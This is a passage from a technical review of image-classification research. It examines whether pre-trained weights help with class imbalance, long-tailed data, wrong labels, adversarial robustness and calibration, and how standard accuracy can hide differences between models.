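Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tested the bias more directly. They removed training images from ImageNet so that a random half of the 1,000 classes became four times as common as the other half. They tested networks on images with the same class proportions as the training set and on images with those proportions reversed.

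Pre-trained networks usually score higher on both tests, so the raw scores do not show whether they cope better with imbalance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore used a measure called effective robustness. They trained a vision transformer from scratch, recorded its two accuracies at many points in training, and fitted a line that predicts the second from the first. (The fit uses a transformed scale, on which the relationship is closer to straight.) For a pre-trained network,

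effective robustness = accuracy on the reversed test − accuracy the line predicts

Suppose the line predicts 50% on the second test for a network that scores 60% on the first, and 61% for one that scores 70%. A pre-trained network that scores 70% and 61% is much more accurate on rare classes than a network that scores 60% and 50%. Its effective robustness is still zero, because a network trained from scratch to 70% on the first test would do equally well on the second.

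The actual result was close to zero for CLIP and for a second pre-trained vision transformer with several fine-tuning methods, and it stayed there when the strength of the imbalance changed. It was slightly negative in the most imbalanced versions, but the line fitted poorly there, so those values mean little. These results agree with the error ratios from 2019. Pre-training improves overall accuracy, and accuracy on rare classes improves about as much as one would expect from the overall gain.

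A theorem about logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, suggests why. If training starts from weights w_init and runs until the loss reaches its minimum, the final weights are

w = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to every training input)

where w* depends only on the training data. The reason is that every training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Such steps cannot change the weights in a direction that no training input has, so in those directions the initial weights survive. In all other directions, every starting point leads to the same result. Pre-training can therefore affect how the classifier treats inputs unlike any in the training set, such as night photographs after training on daytime ones. It cannot affect inputs that the training set covers, even if it covers them unevenly. A deep network can keep traces of its starting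 weights everywhere, so the theorem is only a guide to what happens there.

Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, fine-tuned a deep network with ImageNet weights to recognise 17 species in camera-trap photographs from Kenya. Some training sets had 700 images per species, while others included every available image, so common species dominated. With the larger sets, accuracy rose on common species but fell on rare ones, even though these sets contained at least as many different images of each rare species as the balanced ones. The cause must be the greater weight of common species in training, and pre-training did not prevent the drop in accuracy on rare ones. Hockerts and colleagues did not run this comparison from random weights, so the size of the effect without pre-training is unknown.

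The same bias can affect a rare combination within a class. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are. Networks trained to recognise blond hair tend to rely on gender and do badly on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that CLIP, fine-tuned on CelebA, did little better on its worst group than networks trained from scratch with the same overall accuracy.

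They then fine-tuned CLIP on just 64 images of women, in which every photograph was paired with an edited copy showing the other hair colour. This network was accurate both overall and on its worst group. Training from scratch on such images also reduced the bias, but needed many more of them to reach a similar accuracy. Pre-training therefore reduced the number of unbiased images needed, but did not correct for the biased dataset.

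### Foundation models on long-tailed data

Recent work on long-tailed data usually starts from CLIP, and the rare classes do seem to gain most from this. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) keeps CLIP's image network frozen and trains a small number of added weights, about 0.6 million for ImageNet-LT. The paper compares this with LiVT, which uses the same vision transformer architecture but no outside data. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets. Head classes have more than 100 training images and tail classes fewer than 20.

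| Dataset | Method | All | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | LiVT | 60.9% | 73.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | LIFT+ | 77.0% | 79.9% | 76.1% | 71.7% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | LiVT | 76.1% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 74.8% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | LIFT+ | 79.2% | 73.0% | 79.1% | 80.8% |

On ImageNet-LT, LIFT+ leads by 6 points on head classes and 31 points on tail classes. Error also fell proportionally more on tail classes, by 52% compared with 24% on head classes. On iNaturalist, LIFT+ leads by only 3 points overall and does worse on head classes.

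Shi and colleagues list LiVT under training from scratch, but it fits that label only in that it uses no outside images. *Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers* (2022), which introduced LiVT, describes a first stage in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of the long-tailed images, so its weights are far from random when training on labels begins. The paper also reports that a vision transformer trained with labels alone struggles to match other methods on such data, so a comparison with truly random weights would probably show a bigger gap.

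ImageNet-LT also overstates how well CLIP handles rare classes. Its tail classes are rare only because researchers removed images of them, and many are ordinary objects that are common on the web. CLIP may have learned from thousands of captioned pictures of a class that has five images in ImageNet-LT, and perhaps from some of the test images. Shi and colleagues leave out ImageNet-LT results for one other pre-trained network because its training classes overlap with the dataset's. They also set the classifier's initial weights from phrases such as "a photo of a cat", so each tail class starts with information from CLIP's captions.

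CLIP starts with less of an advantage on iNaturalist because, without further training, it is good at telling broad groups such as kingdoms apart but poor at naming species. The smaller gain on iNaturalist may be the better guide to what a foundation model adds when its own training data do not cover the rare classes well.

The large tail gain on ImageNet-LT seems to conflict with the near-zero effective robustness that Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured on another altered version of ImageNet. Besides the overlap, the number of images probably matters. Their rare classes had a few hundred images each, whereas ImageNet-LT's tail classes have between 5 and 19. In a related test, they tinted half of the training images with a colour that matched the class and the other half with a random colour. Effective robustness was again near zero, and was higher only when just 10% of the images had a random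 tint. They suggest that pre-training may help a network generalise from a small number of exceptions. If so, pre-training helps rare classes mainly by easing the shortage of examples, and helps most when there are only a few.

### When full fine-tuning hurts the tail

The benefit to rare classes also depends on which weights are trained. Shi and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of CLIP with training only the classification head. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones, and overall accuracy was worse, at 71.6% against 73.6% on ImageNet-LT and 46.6% against 48.4% on Places-LT, a long-tailed set of scene photographs. Full fine-tuning did worse even though they searched for the best learning rate and used a loss designed for imbalance.

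During training, that loss adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training data to that class's score. The largest class in ImageNet-LT has 256 times as many images as the smallest, so this adjustment puts the smallest class's score ln 256, or about 5.5, behind the largest's. To make up the difference, the network has to learn a higher score for the rare class. It keeps that higher score at test time, when the adjustment is no longer applied.

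The correction works only if training and test images of the same class produce similar features. Shi and colleagues express the difference as a ratio for each class j:

ζ(j) = P(features given class j, in training) / P(features given class j, in testing)

The loss is correct if ζ(j) = 1. Full fine-tuning can break this condition for a class with five images, because the network is flexible enough to move those five close together in feature space while new images of the class end up elsewhere. The loss on the five training images is then low, so training stops raising the class's score too early, and the network favours other classes on new images of that class.

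Measurements on ImageNet-LT fit this account. Shi and colleagues measured how similar each image's features were to its class average. After full fine-tuning, training and test images from tail classes differed clearly on this measure. The measure is only a proxy for the full feature distribution, which nobody can observe directly. Limiting how much the network can change is a better test of the explanation. When the team fine-tuned only an arbitrarily chosen 0.1% to 2% of the weights, training and test features stayed similar, accuracy on head classes matched full fine-tuning, and accuracy on tail classes was higher. Accuracy tended to fall as the share of trainable weights grew.

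Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025) report a similar problem in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*. They fed class descriptions into the fine-tuning of CLIP's image network and found that tail classes gained much less than head classes. They also attribute this to a mismatch between training and test features, and suggest that a network with few examples of a class learns only some of the forms it can take. Their method builds on the earlier version of LIFT+, so their findings are not fully independent support.

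Limiting how much pre-trained weights could change also protected networks against wrong labels in experiments by Li and Zhang and by Ju and colleagues. With both rare classes and wrong labels, a network whose weights can change too much fits individual training examples at the expense of the class as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues used full fine-tuning and still found large gains for rare classes. However, their smallest CIFAR-10 classes had 250 images, and they compared full fine-tuning with training from random weights, not with training the head alone.

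### Medical images and records

Chen and Su (2026) asked in *SciLT* whether foundation models help as much when the images look nothing like web photographs. For ordinary photographs, they calculate that the earlier version of LIFT+ beats the best of four older methods by a relative 26% on ImageNet-LT, 25% on Places-LT and 4% on iNaturalist. They describe the older methods as trained from scratch, but Shi and colleagues list the same methods as starting from ImageNet weights on Places-LT, so the 25% gain there is between two kinds of pre-training.

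Chen and Su then ran their own comparison on blood cells, skin lesions (the ISIC dataset) and chest X-rays (NIH-Chest). They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, and fine-tuned CLIP's vision transformer by training a small number of added weights. The test sets keep their natural imbalance, so overall and macro accuracy differ. The balanced loss adjusts for class shares.

| Dataset | Loss | From scratch, overall / macro | CLIP, overall / macro |
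|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Cross-entropy | 95.1% / 94.7% | 98.2% / 97.3% |
| Blood | Balanced | 93.8% / 95.8% | 97.6% / 98.2% |
| ISIC | Cross-entropy | 75.3% / 58.1% | 79.9% / 62.2% |
| ISIC | Balanced | 66.5% / 65.9% | 71.1% / 72.4% |
| NIH-Chest | Cross-entropy | 41.0% / 13.6% | 39.7% / 11.1% |
| NIH-Chest | Balanced | 22.2% / 24.6% | 19.7% / 20.8% |

CLIP helped on blood cells and skin lesions but did worse than the small network on chest X-rays, under both losses and both measures. Where it helped, macro accuracy usually rose no more than overall accuracy, so there is little sign that it especially helps rare classes. The exception is skin lesions (ISIC) with the balanced loss, where macro accuracy rose by 6.5 points and overall accuracy by 4.6. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy also did not remove the bias towards common classes. On chest X-rays, CLIP identified 31.9% of images in the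 most common group of findings and none in the rarest group.

The X-ray result suggests that a foundation model does not always help, but it does not isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the two networks also have different architectures and very different sizes, and only the ResNet-18 could change all its weights. Chen and Su leave repeated runs to future work, so the 1.3-point difference in overall accuracy with cross-entropy could be chance. However, the foundation model did worse in all four comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance.

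CLIP may have done poorly because its last layer is too closely fitted to its original task. With the balanced loss, a head attached to the second-to-last layer identified 14.2% of the rarest group of findings, compared with 11.3% for one attached to the last layer. Combining the two layers gave 36.3% overall accuracy and 18.8% macro accuracy. The ResNet-18 with the balanced loss still had a higher macro accuracy, at 24.6%, though its overall accuracy was much lower.

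*A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using the same architecture with and without pre-training at five sizes from 2.2 to 101 million weights. The models predicted medical outcomes from insurance records after training on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients, with positive cases making up between 2.63% and 14.9%. Pre-training improved the area under the precision-recall curve more clearly than it improved the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. The first measure depends more on how well a model finds rare cases among the negatives. At the lowest rate, 100 training patients would include only about three positive cases, so these models faced a severe shortage of examples as well as class imbalance.

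## How can standard accuracy hide the difference?

On Stanford Cars, random and pre-trained weights gave almost the same accuracy with clean labels, but their accuracies differed by 38 points when 60% of the labels were wrong. A researcher can miss such a difference by training only on clean data, testing on very few images of rare classes, trusting wrong test labels, or recording only whether each answer is right.

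### Testing only after clean training

Let A(ε) be a network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images after training at corruption rate ε. Clean accuracy, A(0), is one point on this curve and does not determine how fast the curve falls. Two networks with the same A(0) can therefore have very different accuracies at ε = 0.6, and their curves can cross.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Szczecina and colleagues, the accuracy curves for ImageNet weights and SimCLR pre-training cross as label corruption increases. With clean labels, ImageNet weights gave 89.4% and SimCLR gave 88.6%. This is effectively a tie, because the standard deviations over five runs were 0.8 and 1.2 points, which gives the 0.8-point difference a standard error of about 0.6. At 80% corruption, ImageNet weights gave 33.7% and SimCLR gave 57.2%, a difference of 23.5 points with a standard error of about 3.5. Anyone who chose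 between them on clean accuracy would have picked the worse one for badly labelled data.

A clear lead on clean data can also disappear when many labels are wrong. On the EuroSAT satellite images, DINOv2 weights led a self-supervised method called VICReg by 96.8% to 95.3% with clean labels. With 40% of the labels wrong, VICReg led slightly, by 93.6% to 92.9%.

Features can also hide the difference after clean training. Szczecina and colleagues mapped each CIFAR-10 network's features onto two dimensions and calculated silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when images lie close to others of their own class and far from other classes. ImageNet weights scored 0.37 and SimCLR 0.33 after fine-tuning on clean labels, but 0.13 and 0.27 after fine-tuning with 60% of the labels wrong. Before any fine-tuning, only the SimCLR features formed visible clusters by class.

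### Few rare examples in the test set

Suppose class c makes up a share p_c of the test images, and the network classifies a share a_c of that class correctly. It then gets p_c × a_c of all the test images right from that class alone. Adding up the K classes gives

overall accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p_K a_K

Macro accuracy replaces every p_c with 1/K. The two can differ widely when the shares are unequal, as in this invented example with two classes:

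| Network | Common class (95% of images) | Rare class (5%) | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 93.1 + 2.0 = 95.1% | 69% |
| B | 96% | 78% | 91.2 + 3.9 = 95.1% | 87% |

The common class counts 19 times as much as the rare one in overall accuracy, so a 2-point loss on the common class cancels a 38-point gain on the rare one. Even if network B had matched A on the common class, its overall accuracy would have been only 1.9 points higher.

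The CIFAR test sets are balanced, so this problem does not affect the 2019 CIFAR results. It affects test sets that keep their natural class proportions, such as the skin-lesion images used by Chen and Su. On those images, a balanced loss lowered CLIP's overall accuracy by 8.8 points but raised its macro accuracy by 10.2. Macro accuracy is also an average, so a gain on one rare class can cancel a loss on another.

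### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels can be wrong too. Suppose a share e of them are wrong, with each error equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes and unrelated to the network's answer. A network with true accuracy a can match the recorded label in two ways. Its answer may be right and the label intact, which has probability a(1 − e). Or its answer may be wrong and the label may have changed to that same wrong class, which has probability (1 − a) × e/(K − 1). Adding these gives

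measured accuracy = e/(K − 1) + a × [1 − eK/(K − 1)]

The first term is the same for every network, so it cancels when two networks are compared. Test-label errors of this kind therefore multiply the true accuracy gap between the networks by 1 − eK/(K − 1). With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, the factor is 0.78, and true accuracies of 90% and 80% become 72.2% and 64.4%. On average, the order stays the same until the factor reaches zero, which happens at 90% wrong labels for ten classes.

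Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how common these errors are in ten well-known test sets. A program flagged images whose labels conflicted with a network's predictions. Five paid workers then examined each flagged image, except in the two largest sets, where they examined only a sample. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, and was 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet's validation set. By the formula, random errors at those rates would shrink a gap on CIFAR by at most about 6%, which is negligible compared with the differences that Hendrycks and colleagues found there.

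But real labelling errors are not random, and a network can learn from its training labels the same mistakes that appear in the test labels. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks trained on ImageNet. Correcting the test labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged. They then scored the networks only on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On these images, NASNet-large, a big network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

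Such images make up 2.9% of the test images that have a clear correct label. If their share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 in the overall ranking as well. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more closely, though they could not separate this from other explanations. The way they chose the images may also matter, because a ResNet-50 supplied the suggested corrections for ImageNet, and this could favour networks that make similar predictions.

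Experts checked a sample of images that the program had not flagged and found label problems in 16%, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. That estimate includes images where the recorded label was right but a second label was too. Without those images, the experts' results imply that roughly 9% of the labels are wrong.

Later work gives a similar rate. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images with help from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images should have more than one label. The table shows some of their results, leaving out the images with no valid class.

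| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.2 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 |

Correcting the test labels changes the order when the comparison includes models trained in different ways. SigLIP, which learned from images and captions much as CLIP did, moves from 1.6 points behind DINOv3 to 0.2 ahead. EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that also accepts images, falls from 18.8 points to 13.7. If the label errors were random, the true lead would be about 21 points, so the errors exaggerated the gap. Volkov and colleagues conclude that wrong test labels lower the scores most for models that depend least on supervised training. Some of the change comes from more lenient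 scoring, which now gives a model credit for any valid label.

These results suggest a possible bias in comparisons of random and pre-trained starting weights, although they do not come from such a comparison. If the training and test labels contain the same systematic errors, a network that learns those errors may look better than it is.

Label errors also affect the test sets that researchers use to measure robustness. Volkov and colleagues took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed and counted how often their shared answer contradicted the label. In six test sets derived from ImageNet, this happened between 1.7 and 5.8 times as often as on ImageNet. They treat the excess as label errors, which assumes that the two models do not make more shared mistakes on harder images. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult, where the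 ratio was highest.

### Small changes to the image

Accuracy does not measure how confident a network is in its answers, or how those answers would change if someone altered the images. Hendrycks and colleagues measured both in 2019.

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. In these tests, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this 20 times. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

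At every step, adversarial training runs a shorter attack on the training images and trains the network on the altered versions. Hendrycks and colleagues compared adversarial training from scratch for 100 epochs with adversarial training first on the shrunken ImageNet images and then on CIFAR for 5 epochs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
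|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial, pre-trained | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

The two adversarially trained networks differ by at most 0.2 percentage points in accuracy on unaltered images, but under attack the pre-trained one leads by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100. The ordinary network is the most accurate on unaltered images but fails completely under attack.

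A stronger attack reduced the advantage but did not remove it. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, attacked the pre-trained network on 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images, using 100 steps and 1,000 random starting points. Its accuracy fell to 52.9%, still 7.1 points higher than the randomly initialised network scored under the weaker attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet pre-training, without an attacker, gave no substantial robustness, and neither did pre-training against an attacker that aims for a particular wrong class. After pre-training against an attacker that aims for any wrong class, much of the robustness was already in the features. Training only the last layer on CIFAR-10 gave 46.6% adversarial accuracy, slightly more than full adversarial training from scratch.

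### Confidence

A network's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. The network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the mismatch with the root-mean-square calibration error:

calibration error = √ average of (share correct at confidence c − c)²

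Calibration error was estimated by grouping predictions with similar confidence, 100 at a time. Suppose two networks are each right on 80% of images. One is always 80% confident and the other is always 95% confident. Their accuracies are equal, but their calibration errors are 0 and 15 percentage points.

The team also tested out-of-distribution detection, or recognising images unlike the training data, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Their detector treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would score 50%.

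| Dataset | Calibration error, from scratch | Calibration error, pre-trained | Detection, from scratch | Detection, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 2.9% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.3% | 3.6% | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 8.5% | 4.2% | 71.8% | 73.9% |

Pre-training at least halved the calibration error on every dataset. The training schedule may be part of the reason, since the networks trained from scratch had 100 epochs and the pre-trained ones had 10 or 20. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can still lower the cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident, so long training tends to produce overconfidence.

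Temperature tuning can improve a network's calibration without changing its accuracy, so accuracy cannot measure calibration. The method divides all the class scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, which changes the confidence but never the top class. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the pre-trained network's calibration error from 4.15% to 3.55%. It could also help a network trained from scratch, which would make the difference in the table matter less in practice.

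Pre-training raised the average detection score on CIFAR-100 by 13.7 points, but most of that gain came from two of the eight kinds of unfamiliar image tested, both of them random noise. On those two, the score rose from about 50% to more than 96%. On the other six, the average rose only from 75.7% to 78.3%, with almost no change for two sets of scene photographs or for CIFAR-10 images. On Tiny ImageNet, pre-training made detection worse for four of the eight kinds. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller but more consistent than on CIFAR-100, with some improvement for all eight.

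*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares accuracy with detection of unfamiliar images across 54 ImageNet models. Among weak and middling models, the two rise together almost linearly. Above about 75% accuracy, detection varies much more on one of the test sets, and the pre-training data make more difference. But some of the best models were pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which the "unfamiliar" images also came from.

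### When standard accuracy is a good guide

In many of these studies, the pre-trained network also has higher clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Szczecina and colleagues, both pre-trained networks beat the randomly initialised one with clean labels and at every corruption rate. The clean result alone would have been enough to choose pre-trained over random weights, but not to tell how much that choice would matter with corrupted labels.

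There is also broad evidence that ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on new kinds of data. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and tested each on images like its training data and on images from another source, such as a newly collected test set or photographs from different cameras. On a suitable scale, the two accuracies often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of its test set, the line explained 99.7% of the variation between models. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but not away from it.

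They also give a simple case in which the line must appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, and a flat boundary separates them. Accuracy then depends only on how far each cloud's centre is from the boundary, compared with the cloud's spread. Suppose the new data multiply the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also move the centres in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction runs almost parallel to any fixed boundary, so the movement hardly matters, and

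Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 81.5% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

The argument assumes that the direction of the change is unrelated to the model. An attacker violates this assumption by choosing the direction that most harms a particular model, which is why adversarial accuracy can differ so much between models with equal clean accuracy. Pre-training can also violate it if the pre-training data contain information about the new conditions.

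Standard accuracy sometimes hides the difference between pre-trained and randomly initialised networks. On both old and new data, networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights were more accurate than those trained from scratch. On the new CIFAR-10 test set and on satellite images, both kinds of network followed the same line relating accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data, with the fine-tuned networks further up it. On animal photographs from new camera locations, the fine-tuned networks followed a different line, so standard accuracy alone was not enough to compare the two starting points. Miller and colleagues suggest that networks learn about a wider range of camera angles from ImageNet.

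In one tumour-recognition task, models' accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals had no linear relationship with their accuracy on tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar tissue scored anywhere from 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new tissue.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on images that are altered by gradually increasing amounts. Larger models did better on these images, but the paper attributes this to their higher standard accuracy. In one family of models, larger models had no advantage once the analysis accounted for standard accuracy.

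These studies change the test images, not the training labels, so they do not contradict the finding that networks with similar clean accuracy can respond very differently to wrong training labels.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A line fitted across weak and strong models helps little in comparing models with nearly equal accuracy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one set of weights pre-trained on JFT-300M. They tested all of them on degraded images and on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation.

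| Test images | ResNet-50, from scratch | BiT, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies of each network were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied up to about 20 times as much on degraded ones. Within each group, ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do best on degraded images. It did predict which group would do better, since BiT was far ahead on every test, though BiT is also a bigger network, so this is not a clean test of pre-training. Ordinary accuracy is therefore informative when networks differ by 10 points but not when they differ by 0.1, so it helps least when random and pre-trained weights tie on clean data.

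Pre-training did not remove the variation. D'Amour and colleagues also took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned ten copies of it to detect eye disease. Two of the copies were similarly calibrated on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type.

The same difficulty arises with recent blood-cell classifiers. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares models that all score between 98% and 99.7% on familiar images. These scores were too close together to fit a useful line, so effective robustness, which measures distance from that line, added no information beyond the models' ranking on images from new scanners.

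Average accuracy on new data can also hide failures, for the same reason that overall accuracy hides failures on rare classes. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, some from scratch and some with pre-training. They searched the new test images for groups on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all the images, but −0.60 over a selected 77% of them. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions affecting the lining of the lungs.

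Finding negative correlations is less surprising than it sounds, because the search looked for them. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. In randomly chosen groups of images, the correlation stayed positive. The size of the problem also varied, and in a set of sketches the group with a negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

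Wrong training labels can reverse the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on a whole new test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of site was artificially linked to the region of the world, then tested them on images without that link. With clean training labels, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also did better on the new images. When the researchers corrupted the labels with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every one, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. If training left some wrong labels unfitted, for instance because it stopped early, the relationship stayed positive but was weaker.

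Their explanation is that the irrelevant details a network uses to memorise wrong labels may do little harm on familiar images, but a change of conditions can alter many of them together. For a linear classifier that uses m such details, they prove that the change turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = m(τg − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

The classifier puts weights of size between τ and M on m irrelevant details, and its highest score is C. The change pushes against those weights with average strength g and random spread σ. The result applies when C is at most τgm. With τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, g = σ = 1 and C = 5, raising m from 60 to 100 raises the guaranteed minimum chance of an error from 19% to 96%.

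All the networks in the satellite experiment were pre-trained on ImageNet, but standard accuracy still became unreliable once they had memorised the wrong labels.

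## What should a comparison measure and hold fixed?

Different measures of robustness to wrong labels can rank the same networks differently, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Szczecina and colleagues.

### Four scores for one experiment

They trained networks with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels wrong. The area under the error curve is the average error over this range, with the first and last errors counting half as much as the others:

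area = (½E₀ + E₂₀ + E₄₀ + E₆₀ + ½E₈₀) / 4

Training from scratch gave errors of 16.7%, 19.6%, 27.0%, 40.5% and 72.7%, for an area of 33.0. The earlier estimate of 38 was higher because it extended the range to completely random labels. The table compares this measure with three others.

| Measure | From scratch | ImageNet weights | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the error curve | 33.0 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
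| Accuracy lost between 0% and 60% corruption (points) | 23.8 | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy lost between 0% and 80% corruption (points) | 56.0 | 55.8 | 31.5 |
| Error at 80% divided by error at 0% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

SimCLR does best on every measure, but the result for ImageNet weights depends on which measure is used. ImageNet weights reduce the area by 28% but make almost no difference to the accuracy lost by 80% corruption. On the last measure they look worse than random weights because their clean error was so low.

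The area and the loss give different results partly because the area equals the clean error plus the average loss over the range. The sum is 16.7 + 16.2 from scratch and 10.6 + 13.3 with ImageNet weights, so two-thirds of the improvement in area comes from better accuracy on clean labels. The 80% rate, where ImageNet weights did least well, has a weight of only one eighth.

The near-tie at 80% is also uncertain. The five runs with ImageNet weights varied so much that the 0.2-point difference between the two losses has a standard error of about 3.4 points. These results are compatible with a true difference of 8 points in either direction.

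Someone choosing a network for badly labelled data needs to know each one's error, preferably at the corruption rate they expect rather than averaged over rates they don't. The drop from a network's own clean score helps in deciding whether to pay for better labels, since it shows how much accuracy they could recover. It is a poor way to choose between networks, because one that learned little from clean labels has little accuracy to lose. Neither score shows whether pre-training protects against wrong labels or just makes the network better in general, unless the networks being compared have equal clean accuracy.

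### Effective robustness

The usual tool for this is effective robustness, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied to class imbalance. It comes from research on changed test images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a changed one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

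Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under distribution shift minus the accuracy predicted from its standard accuracy. The prediction comes from a line fitted to 78 ordinary ImageNet models. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 82% for one with 90%. If the models score 75% and 76% under shift, their effective robustness is +5 and −6 points.

A model can have high effective robustness without being useful, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a model's accuracy on the changed test. A technique is worth using only if both values are positive. On a test that takes a model's worst result across several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models, because adversarial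 training had lowered accuracy on both the standard and the changed test.

The same idea works for label corruption, but each point on the line needs two trained networks, one trained on clean labels and one on corrupted labels, whereas a changed test set needs only one. The line should come from randomly initialised networks with a wide range of clean accuracies, including those that the pre-trained networks reach. Szczecina and colleagues had only one randomly initialised network at each corruption rate, with a clean accuracy of 83.3%, so their results cannot provide a line. Training from scratch can reach higher accuracy, since Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 this way to 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10.

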